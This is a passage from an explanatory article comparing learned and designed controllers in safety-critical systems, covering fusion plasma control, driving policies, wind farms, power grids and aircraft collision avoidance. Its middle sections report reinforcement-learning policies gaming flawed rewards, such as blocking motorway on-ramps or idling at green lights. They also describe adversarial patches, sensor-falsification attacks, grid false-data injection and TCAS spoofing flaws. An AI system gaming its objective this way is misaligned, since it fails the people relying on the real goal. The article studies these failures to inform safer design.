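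Learning can also take place outside the control loop. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, used reinforcement learning to plan how to shut a plasma down safely, then programmed the plan into the conventional control system by hand. Schoellig and colleagues describe using an algorithm to learn good settings for a PID, LQR or MPC controller from a few trials. The tuned controller keeps the properties that come with its structure.

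Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC to produce more fusion power than it takes to sustain the plasma. SPARC was not yet running when the company and Google DeepMind announced a partnership in October 2025. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes research on learned policies that would move the plasma's exhaust heat around to avoid damaging any one part of the wall. It also suggests using reinforcement learning to tune conventional controllers.

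### PID against reinforcement learning on EXL-50U

The most direct comparison in fusion comes from EXL-50U, a compact tokamak that the Chinese company ENN operates. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares PID, LQR and reinforcement learning at controlling the plasma's vertical position.

In simulation, each controller had to raise the plasma by 5 cm, hold it there and bring it back, all within 250 ms. The researchers derived the LQR gains and trained the network on a model of one recorded discharge, then tested both controllers on a model of another. They also tested versions of the LQR and the network with an added integral term, which PID already has. The error score below gives more weight to later errors, and lower is better.

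| Controller | Error score | Time to settle | Root-mean-square coil voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.7 | 77 ms | 35.7 V |
| LQR | 96.1 | Did not settle | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral term | 9.2 | 79 ms | 36.8 V |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 10 ms | 24.4 V |
| Reinforcement learning with integral term | 3.1 | 19 ms | 30.3 V |

PID's error score was less than half that of the basic learned policy, although the learned policy settled faster and used less voltage. The learned policy with an integral term had the best score. Adding an integral term to LQR reduced its error by a factor of ten, a bigger improvement than replacing LQR with the basic learned policy. A trial that compared only basic LQR and the basic learned policy would have made learning look far more important than it was.

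In seven discharges on the real machine, PID controlled the plasma for 100 ms and the learned policy controlled it for the next 100 ms. The average error was typically between 1 and 5 mm for both, but the learned policy used less voltage every time. Because PID always went first, changes in the plasma between the two periods could explain some of the difference.

In one of these discharges, the learned policy stayed in control for another 100 ms while the plasma's current was falling. The plasma drifted from its target and oscillated more and more. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the plasma and the model used in training. PID was not in control during that phase and might also have performed poorly.

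The PID controller in this trial was the one EXL-50U normally uses. It holds some plasmas to within millimetres, but those in a different magnetic configuration oscillate by about 5 cm. A better-tuned PID controller might control those plasmas well enough to make a learned one unnecessary.

### Failures too rare for these trials to measure

Losing control of the plasma matters more to the operators of EXL-50U than an error of a few millimetres. In a series of 251 discharges, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma. Uncontrolled vertical movement caused 77% of these disruptions, so it ended about 29% of all discharges. The comparison on the real machine covered only 0.7 s of operation per controller, which is too short for average error to show which controller would cause fewer disruptions.

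The other fusion trials were also small. Subbotin and colleagues calculated their error statistics from the last 100 ms of each run, which leaves out the moments just after the network takes over. The TCV shutdown experiment had nine discharges, two of which were used to fix a software problem, and its researchers urge caution about their statistics. They add that a tokamak's behaviour drifts over time, for example as the condition of its walls changes, so even a larger trial's results might not hold a year later.

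Even a perfect score gives little information about rare failures. The learned drone policy succeeded from all 50 starting positions on the realistic model, but a policy that fails 5% of the time would also get a perfect score in about 8% of such tests. Similarly, if the insulin network described earlier gives any dangerous doses, they are probably among the 1% that did not closely match the original algorithm's.

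Suppose a learned braking rule behaves exactly like the rule proved safe earlier, except that it fails to brake in one approach out of 10,000. A trial of 50 approaches would have a 99.5% chance of showing no difference between the two rules. Testers would need about 30,000 approaches to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

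## How learned rules fail

Small trials seldom reveal how a controller fails, so researchers provoke failures. They put a trained rule in unfamiliar surroundings, reward it for the wrong thing or falsify its sensor readings. Designed rules can also fail under these conditions, but the causes are usually easier to trace.

### Situations outside the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a rule was trained on and those it is used in. Training fits the rule to data and does very little to control its output in situations unlike that data.

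Suppose developers train a braking rule at speeds of 10 to 20 m/s, and the fitted border between "hold" and "brake" is a straight line, d = 3v − 16.7. The border that was proved safe earlier, 0.5v + v²/12, is a curve. Between 10 and 20 m/s the line is at most 2.1 m from the curve and always on the cautious side, so the rule would pass any collision test at those speeds. At 40 m/s, however, the rule doesn't trigger braking until the gap is below 103.3 m, but the car needs 133.3 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at 19 m/s or more.

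This error can't be detected from the network's confidence. Suppose the network converts distance from its border into a probability using an S-shaped curve that reaches 73% at one metre. At 40 m/s with 120 m left, the car can no longer stop in time, but the input lies 16.7 m on the "hold" side of the border, so the network gives holding speed a probability of 99.999994%. This probability depends on the input's distance from the border, not on whether the developers had any data near that input.

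A learned rule with a small average error can also fail badly in a single situation. An average error of 1 m over 1,000 situations is compatible with an error of 1,000 m in one of them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) tested six published driving policies on 246 recorded scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, comparing their plans for edited versions of each scene. The policies' ranking on standard driving benchmarks did not hold for such scenes at a new site. When the pedestrian stood on the planned path, only 1.9% of the responses were genuine avoidance. Because the plans were never driven, the test may miss corrections that the policies would have made a moment later.

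Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, did let the policies drive, in a simulator called CARLA. They built 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a single change that the policies had not met in training, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. Seven learned drivers completed 22.8% fewer routes successfully, on average, after the change. For the four strongest, the loss depended heavily on what the change required of them:

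| Change | Right response | Fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless object near the car's path | Drive on | Minor |
| Unfamiliar look of something ahead | Slow down or stop | 7.2% |
| Unfamiliar obstacle or layout | Steer around it | 33.6% |
| Situation that needs an unfamiliar manoeuvre | For example, wait at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |

Perception errors cannot explain all of these failures, because one of the driving models, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator. It scored 100 out of 100 at some roadworks but 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. PlanT had apparently learned to change lanes for cones, which had always accompanied a blocked lane in training. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way.

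A planner with hand-written rules lost only 1.8% on the same routes, but the comparison is unfair because the planner also received exact positions, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its score mainly confirms that the routes are drivable.

Some changes in driving conditions degrade learned policies far more than others. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained policies on recorded drives and changed one condition at a time in simulation. Going from countryside to city or from day to night reduced performance by about 31% each, replacing cars with animals by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%. When conditions changed together, the effects did not simply add up. Some pairs of changes partly cancelled out, while a change of season combined with a change from day to night was especially harmful.

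Broader training helps a great deal. In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, a policy trained from scratch succeeded in 57.2% of unfamiliar conditions on average, while policies that received their visual features from large networks trained on internet images succeeded in 84% to 88.5%. The best policy took about 2.4 s per decision, long enough for the braking car to travel 47 m at 20 m/s. The policy that scored 84% took about 0.04 s.

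Designed rules also depend on conditions being roughly what their designers assumed. The National Academies note that a conventional safety case works only if the system operates in environments like those considered during design. For the braking car on a wet road and the Conestoga rocket, the false assumption was a number that an engineer could check. PlanT depended on an assumption about cones that was not written down anywhere and became apparent only when somebody removed the cones.

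### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

A policy can also fail in familiar conditions by doing what its reward encourages, which researchers call reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward itself from loopholes in the training environment, such as a simulator bug that lets a policy skip the task, and adds that the two overlap. The earlier braking reward was itself flawed because it favoured hitting the obstacle at full speed once a collision was certain.

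In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied rewards that look sensible because they normally correlate with the real goal. In one simulation, a few automated cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is to shorten everyone's total commute, but the reward is average speed. Higher speeds mean shorter commutes in ordinary traffic, but the trained cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps.

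In a hypothetical example, 100 cars share a motorway at an average speed of 15 m/s. Holding ten of them on the ramp indefinitely and letting the other 90 drive at 25 m/s raises the average across all 100 cars to 22.5 m/s, even though the ten held cars never reach their destinations.

In a second simulation, a policy doses insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes. The goal is the patient's health, but the reward gives priority to reducing the cost of insulin. The scores below measure the real goal in thousands of points, as the median of five training runs, and values closer to zero are better:

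| Policy | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, before training | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the flawed reward | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward, with a penalty for unusual situations | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the real goal | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Training on the flawed reward made traffic 25 times worse and insulin control eight times worse than no training. The penalty in the third row discourages the policy from reaching situations and taking actions in them that would be rare under the ordinary policy. It removed most of the damage, but Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best of several penalty strengths, which a developer could identify only by measuring the real goal.

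Penalising unusual doses without considering the resulting glucose levels did not improve on the ordinary insulin policy. A policy that gives slightly too little insulin each time stays close to the ordinary policy on every dose, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A close match between individual actions, like that of the insulin network described earlier, is therefore not enough to show that a policy is safe.

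A better reward is the more direct remedy. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) found that policies trained with a popular driving reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The reward gave a car points for matching a recommended speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time, so a car could easily collect points by sitting through the short green phase and waiting for the next red. Many policies stopped doing this later in training, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly.

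Jaeger and colleagues instead paid for the share of the route completed, reduced the payment during minor offences and ended the drive at a collision. Since a route can be completed only once, waiting earns nothing. They trained policies with both rewards and two batch sizes, a batch being the amount of experience behind each round of updates. The driving scores, averaged over five training runs, were:

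| Reward | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended speed, position and direction | 34 | 2 |
| Route completed | 21 | 38 |

The simpler reward performed worse with small batches because it gives a policy less guidance early in training. With large batches, policies trained on the older reward stayed still on many routes and collected points for correct position and direction. Extending training with the simpler reward to 300 million steps raised the score to 64.

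Training a policy on the same score used to evaluate it does not guarantee good driving. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one driving benchmark checks a planned path only at 3 s and 5 s, so a policy trained on that score could plan a path that strays between those times. It instead checks the path every second during training. Penalties alone do not work well either. In *DriveMind* (2025), policies that got no reward for progress barely moved.

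Designed rules can also contain bad trade-offs. A rule-based planner scored 73 on Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, helped by advance information about each scenario, but it averaged only 12.5 km/h and broke the minimum-speed rule 4.5 times as often as the best learned policy. A designed optimiser also has no built-in protection against a wrong objective. A predictive controller set to maximise average speed would block the ramp too if its model and horizon allowed it to find that plan. Reinforcement learning is more likely to find such plans because it searches a wider range of behaviour.

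### Manipulated readings and scenes

Some failures require an adversary to choose the input. Suppose a rule adds up 10,000 pixel brightnesses, each between 0 and 1 and each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and brakes if the total is positive. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the most damaging direction shifts the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by 0.01. Many real networks respond to small changes in a similar way, although they are not simple sums, so a test with random noise can badly understate the effect of a deliberate change.

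*Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches placed in recorded driving scenes. With a patch optimised to mislead driving planners, 22.8% of one planner's plans came dangerously close to a collision, up from 4.9%. In a test on one recorded drive, a patch with a random texture had no systematic effect.

A physical change can make a learned driver fail even if it was not optimised against any particular network. One Fail2Drive scenario blocks the road with a large wall, usually with a photograph of a road on it. The scores of the four strongest drivers fell from about 100 to 0, and several steered along the road in the picture. One of the four had lidar, which measures distance with a laser and is unaffected by a photograph, but it did not react to the wall either.

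In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) tested a learned controller on a simulated wind farm. An upwind turbine slows the air reaching the one behind it, so turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind can raise total output. The controller chose the angles for two turbines. A second network, the adversary, learned to reduce the output by adding errors to the sensor readings, within fixed limits such as 10° for wind direction.

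A controller for two wind turbines, trained with ordinary random sensor noise, produced 39% less power under the worst attack than if both turbines had faced the wind. It also set angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real machine. Another controller, trained against a series of adversaries, produced 7.9% more power than that baseline in its worst case. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary greatly between training runs, and some controllers in the series lost the ability to handle accurate readings while being trained to resist false ones.

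A designed controller that used a model of the airflow was also attacked. It could not fall below the baseline in this test, because the turbines always measured their angles from the true wind direction. Real turbines usually have limits that prevent extreme misalignment, and these would protect a learned controller too.

### False data in a power grid

Designed systems are vulnerable to false readings even when they check them. A power grid's control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the grid's state from many meters. In a common simplified model, the readings z depend on the state x as follows:

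z = Hx + e

H is a table of numbers determined by the grid's layout and lines, and e is the meters' ordinary error. The computer finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings and calculates the residual, the overall size of z − Hx̂. If the residual exceeds a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad.

Suppose a small grid has three meters and two unknown quantities, whose true values are 5 and 3. Two meters read the quantities directly and the third reads their difference, so the readings are 5, 3 and 2. If somebody changes the first reading to 8, the three readings are no longer consistent. The best fit leaves a residual of 1.7, which would set off an alarm with a threshold of 1. But if the third reading is also changed to 5, the readings 8, 3 and 5 fit with zero residual, and the control centre's estimate of the first quantity is 8.

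Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in general. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any chosen error c, they become

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

The altered readings are exactly what untampered meters would give if the state were x + c, so the residual stays the same. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, altering ten was usually enough to put a chosen error into one state variable.

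The attack requires knowing the grid's current layout, which changes often, and altering meters that are usually behind locked doors. Liu and colleagues used a linear model that is less accurate for large grids, and they note that experienced operators might notice something odd.

The attacker exploits the same explicit model that lets engineers analyse the estimator. Defenders can also use that model to work out which meters to protect. In the tiny grid, protecting any two of the three meters is enough, because two untampered readings determine both quantities and a false third reading would stand out. Nobody can work out in the same way which pixels of a camera image to protect.

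### Do designed rules fail more predictably?

A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, just as a formula does. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, contrast conventional software, which also behaves this way, with learning systems whose future behaviour nobody can predict, but that description fits rules that keep learning in service. It is more useful to ask whether engineers can tell in advance when a rule will fail and how badly.

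Engineers can often calculate how badly the designed braking rule will fail without observing a crash, because its assumption about the road is written down and the harm grows gradually as the road departs from it. If the road allows braking at 5 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, the worst impact from 20 m/s is at 8.2 m/s. At 4 m/s² it is 11.5 m/s, and at 3 m/s² it is the 14.1 m/s calculated earlier.

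Neither property is universal among designed rules. A tiny error in actuator strength destabilised Doyle's example, and the integer overflow stopped the car from braking above a certain speed. Interlocks switch abruptly by design. At Warsaw and on the 737 MAX, the logic acted as specified, but its designers had not foreseen the consequences in the situations that arose.

Some learned rules degrade gradually. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), a learned policy strayed an average of 2.29 m from its path when the aircraft's simulated aerodynamics varied at random, and 2.77 m when an adversary chose the variations. A policy can also be trained for smoothness, so that its actions change little when its observations do. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) cites an earlier proof that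 the size of these changes in action limits how much performance a policy can lose to false observations.

The claim is therefore sound when a designed rule responds smoothly and an assumption that engineers wrote down turns out to be false. It is much weaker when nobody noticed making the assumption. Learned rules are at a disadvantage because they rely mostly on unnoticed assumptions. Tests can uncover some of these assumptions, as Mallak and Maalouf's did for darkness and rain, but *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends claiming robustness only for the conditions tested.

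### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If engineers cannot list in advance the situations in which a learned rule will fail, they can try to have the system recognise them as they occur. A detector typically scores how unfamiliar each input is, for example by measuring its distance from the training data or the disagreement among several separately trained networks. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

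Choosing the threshold is difficult because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. A car that makes two decisions a second would then have about 360 false alarms an hour. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 530 is genuine. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar inputs.

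Detection is still far from solved. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes run-time monitoring as limited by the lack of ground truth. While the car is driving, the monitor has no correct description of the road to compare with the network's output, so it cannot easily check whether the network has misread the scene. The report also criticises much robustness research for considering only narrow, artificial changes to images instead of practical concerns such as rain, fog and altered scenes. It also notes that in medicine, every new patient may differ from the training data in some way.

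Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also an unreliable way to detect dangerous ones. The learned drivers in Fail2Drive mostly coped with harmless oddities beside the road, and a detector that stopped the car for each oddity would have made the driving worse. The printed wall is dangerous but may look ordinary to a camera. The power grid's residual check has the same weakness, since it detects readings that disagree with each other but misses false readings that agree.

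Correct perception does not guarantee safe action. On one blocked road in Fail2Drive, a learned driver correctly detected the vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

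## Aircraft collision avoidance implemented three ways

Airliners carry a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Engineers have implemented this function as hand-written rules, as an optimised table and as a neural network that imitates a table. The rules have been in service for decades and the network is a research prototype, but all three do the same kind of job, so we can compare how far people can check each one.

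### TCAS II

Regulators worldwide require large passenger and cargo aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II. Once a second, it sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. It first warns pilots of a possible threat with the words "Traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, but never to turn.

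*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes how the rules work. The basic quantity is the time to closest approach, which is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 6/900 of an hour, or 24 seconds.

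This estimate can be too long when aircraft converge slowly. At half a nautical mile and a closing speed of 10 knots, the estimate is three minutes, but a turn by either aircraft could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore uses a modified time that is always shorter and falls to zero once the aircraft are within a set distance of each other.

TCAS issues an advisory only if the modified time is below a threshold and the other aircraft is on course to come too close in altitude. The time thresholds are generally longer at higher altitudes. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) plot a head-on encounter between two level aircraft at around 8,000 ft, where the advisory comes about 26 seconds before they pass. With that threshold, the pair 24 seconds apart would have received their advisory two seconds ago.

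To choose a direction, TCAS simulates both a climb and a descent. It assumes that the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 ft/min. This moves a level aircraft about 436 ft in 24 seconds. If the aircraft starts 200 ft above a level intruder, climbing would leave them 636 ft apart and descending only 236 ft, so TCAS chooses the climb. It then looks for a milder instruction in the same direction, such as "do not descend", that would still leave enough room. If both aircraft have TCAS, they exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down.

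Several organisations developed these rules over decades. They simulated large numbers of encounters, adjusted the rules by hand when an encounter went badly, and ran the simulations again. By 2010, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the logic contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". Engineers who corrected one part found unexpected effects in others. Version 7.1 made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

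In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany, in one of the situations the rules did not cover, and 71 people died. TCAS told one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew obeyed TCAS and also descended. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, say that reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the logic did not allow it. Engineers later modified the logic for this situation.

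Pilots still often disregard advisories. The Air Current, an aviation news site, cites FAA figures showing that 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend. Frequent needless alerts may be one reason. In busy US airspace, more than 80% of TCAS advisories occur during normal operations, and about half occur when aircraft pass each other with a planned 500 ft vertical separation.

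### ACAS X and the Bellman equation

In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its engineers describe the problem as a Markov decision process instead of writing rules for when to alert. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state, and a cost for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

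The simplified version in the 2010 report describes each state with five quantities: the difference in altitude, the time to closest approach, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and the status of any advisory already issued. A grid with 21 values for each of the first four and 11 for the last has 21⁴ × 11, or about 2.14 million, states. Random accelerations represent the unpredictable motion of both aircraft. A collision carries a penalty of 1, and an alert carries a smaller penalty that the designers choose.

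The best action in each state follows from the Bellman equation:

J(s) = minimum over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

J(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards. For each action a, the computer adds the immediate cost c to the average of J over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities P. It then chooses the action with the lowest total. Q-learning estimates much the same totals from experience, but here the computer can calculate J without experience because the model supplies the probabilities. The calculation starts at the moment of closest approach, where the costs are known, and works backwards.

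Suppose altitude is divided into bands, and a collision occurs if both aircraft are in the same band at closest approach. The penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.1 for each step under an advisory. Without an advisory, the equipped aircraft stays in its band with probability 0.6 and drifts one band up or down with probability 0.2 each. If told to climb, it rises one band with probability 0.8, rises two with probability 0.1, and stays in its band with probability 0.1. If told to descend, it moves down with the same probabilities.

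One step before closest approach, with both aircraft in the same band, waiting costs 0.6 and climbing costs 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The table therefore stores "climb" and a cost of 0.2. If the aircraft are one band apart, the best action is to move away, at a cost of 0.1. If they are two bands apart, waiting costs nothing. The computer now has what it needs for the step before. With both aircraft in the same band, the costs are:

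- **Wait:** 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16
- **Climb:** 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.20

The best action is to wait one step, because the aircraft may drift apart. The optimised logic in a simplified version of ACAS X also waits, delaying some alerts for aircraft at nearly the same altitude until it is clearer which will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay.

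The table is only as good as the probabilities used to compute it. If the model assumes that every pilot takes exactly 5 seconds to react, the best action with less than 5 seconds left is not to alert, because the model penalizes alerts and one this late cannot help. The full model allows for a wide range of reaction times, so ACAS X can still alert when only a quick pilot could respond in time.

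The 2012 version of the table took about 10 minutes to compute on a desktop computer and occupied about 300 MB. In flight, the system updates its estimate of the situation, a set of weighted possible states, once a second. The computer looks up the penalty for every advisory in each state and picks the advisory with the lowest weighted average. This method is approximate because it treats all uncertainty about the state as if it would vanish at the next step. The approximation should do little harm here, since climbing or descending hardly changes what the sensors can measure.

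The Air Current describes the ACAS X tables as a product of machine learning, but data from recorded flights affect the rule only through the model.

### Retuning by changing costs

Designers can make the simple example alert earlier by lowering the cost of an advisory from 0.1 to 0.01 and solving the equation again, without changing the program that reads the table. Two steps before closest approach, the cost of climbing is then 0.029 and the cost of waiting is 0.070, so the new table alerts one step sooner.

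Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of such tuning over fifteen months, in which people still had to spot bad behaviour and decide which penalty to change. The first version of ACAS X reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, its advisory changed direction ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one, which replaced many climbs and descents with gentler instructions.

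After the ninth round, ACAS X compared with TCAS as follows:

| Measure | Change from TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of a near mid-air collision | −59% |
| All alerts | −50% or −59% (the paper gives both) |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | −28% |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | −53% |
| Advisories later strengthened | +6% |

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. In simulation, TCAS reduced the number of near mid-air collisions to 3.60% of the number without any system, and ACAS X reduced it to 1.48%. Both systems also caused some that would not otherwise have happened, but ACAS X caused half as many as TCAS.

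Real collisions are so rare that the researchers had to rely on simulation. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet airliners at about one per 100 million flight hours. The risk figures come from millions of encounters generated by a model of US air traffic, while the alert figures come from replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters. TCAS had issued alerts in all the recorded encounters, so those in which only ACAS X would have alerted are missing, and the alert comparison probably favors ACAS X.

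More recent figures show a smaller safety benefit. In March 2026, The Air Current reported a 20% reduction in collision risk and a 65% reduction in nuisance alerts. Changes to ACAS X since 2013 or different test encounters could explain the gap.

ACAS X can also do badly in situations that its model omits. The 2012 version issued 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because its model did not include such approaches. The team responded by developing ACAS Xo, a variant with a separate table for them. The general version for airliners is ACAS Xa.

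### Comparing the table with proved safe regions

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked a development version of the ACAS Xa table against a mathematical proof. For each advisory, they first worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory cannot lead to a near-collision. To find it, they traced the path of an aircraft that accelerates at a quarter of g to the advised vertical speed and then holds that speed. An aircraft that obeys a climb advisory will be on or above this path, so an intruder is in the safe region if, at every moment, it is more than 500 ft away horizontally or more than 100 ft below the path. For a descend advisory, the vertical condition is that the intruder is more than 100 ft above the path. They proved that the regions are safe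 with the theorem prover KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

A computer then compared these regions with the advisory at every one of the 648,591,384,375 points on the table's grid. With an assumed pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, about 15 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was potentially unsafe but another was provably safe. At the other 97.7%, either the table's advisory was safe or no advisory could be proved safe. These are percentages of grid points, many of which represent situations that rarely occur in flight.

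In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards an intruder that is 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft/s, so they will pass in about 22 seconds. If the pilot keeps climbing at this rate, the aircraft will be about 1,000 ft above the intruder when they pass. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 ft, the intruder descends 1,111 ft, and they pass only 67 ft apart vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers then began to improve.

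Many of the other counterexamples may be false alarms, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later. The proof also assumes that neither aircraft turns and that the intruder has no collision avoidance system. The results for the safe points are limited too, because the comparison covered only grid points and left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. Between grid points, ACAS X interpolates the stored costs, which can produce an advisory that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points.

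### Compressing the drone version into a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, can issue turn advisories. Its table for these uses seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, two angles, both speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. Every added quantity multiplies the number of states, and the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The developers reduced it by a factor of 180. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues started from this smaller table, which still had 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers in more than 2 GB.

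The researchers trained a neural network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the table's scores. The network takes up only 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. The best two scores in a state are often close, so even a small error can change the advisory. When they trained the network to minimise ordinary squared error, it reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Increasing the penalty for errors that could change which advisory came first raised this to 90–94%.

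Overall, the best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states, about 2.5 million. The disagreement was larger among turns, presumably because most states need no advisory. A second method, which merged similar parts of the table, changed the best advisory in only 0.34% of states but still needed 813 MB.

Julian and colleagues then simulated 1.5 million encounters:

| Probability per encounter | Table | Network |
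|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 0.0155% | 0.0127% |
| Alert | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Reversal | 0.74% | 0.69% |

The neural network copy did better than the table on all three measures, although it was trained only to match the table. The table uses the nearest grid point, so its advice changes in jumps, while the network interpolates smoothly between points and sometimes alerts earlier. In one encounter, this let the drone pass safely in front of an intruder that it would otherwise have hit. However, most of the encounters were near misses, and earlier alerts might be a nuisance in ordinary traffic. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that using a neural network raises significant concerns for certification.

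### Standards, service and security in 2026

The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa and Xo took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022, according to *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023). European rules have accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II since 10 March 2025, as FlightGlobal reported. The FAA released equipment standards for ACAS Xu on 2 March 2026.

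Sources disagree about how widely the new system is used. The Air Current reported in March 2026 that the FAA had not yet certified any commercial version of ACAS X, but the International Federation of Airworthiness describes ACAS Xa as already replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft. The Air Current's statement is more specific, so widespread use in the United States at that time seems unlikely.

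Pressure to adopt ACAS X grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. US accident investigators have recommended requiring ACAS X on aircraft that now carry TCAS. The new logic alone would not have given the airliner's crew an instruction, because the collision was about 300 ft above the ground and both TCAS and ACAS Xa issue no resolution advisories below 1,000 ft. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system, but with ACAS X, its pilots would have received a traffic alert 73 seconds before impact.

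In response, the House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10 (AVweb, *House Passes ALERT Act*, 2026). The version before House committees in March would have required airborne collision avoidance systems on airplanes by the end of 2031 (Reuters, *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms*, 2026). By 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had agreed on requirements for ADS-B In but were still negotiating military provisions (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). ACAS X needs ADS-B In equipment, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast.

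TCAS II also has security flaws. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), described two of them in a security advisory on 21 January 2025. In the first, an attacker transmits false position signals, which can make non-existent aircraft appear on the display and may trigger needless advisories. In the second, an attacker impersonates a ground station and sets TCAS to its lowest sensitivity, at which it issues no resolution advisories.

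CISA's advisory *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* lists no remedy for the false signals. Either ACAS X or a newer transponder fixes the second flaw, so the fix apparently does not depend on ACAS X's optimised table. CISA considers attacks outside a laboratory unlikely and knew of none when it published the advisory.

### What reviewers can check in each version

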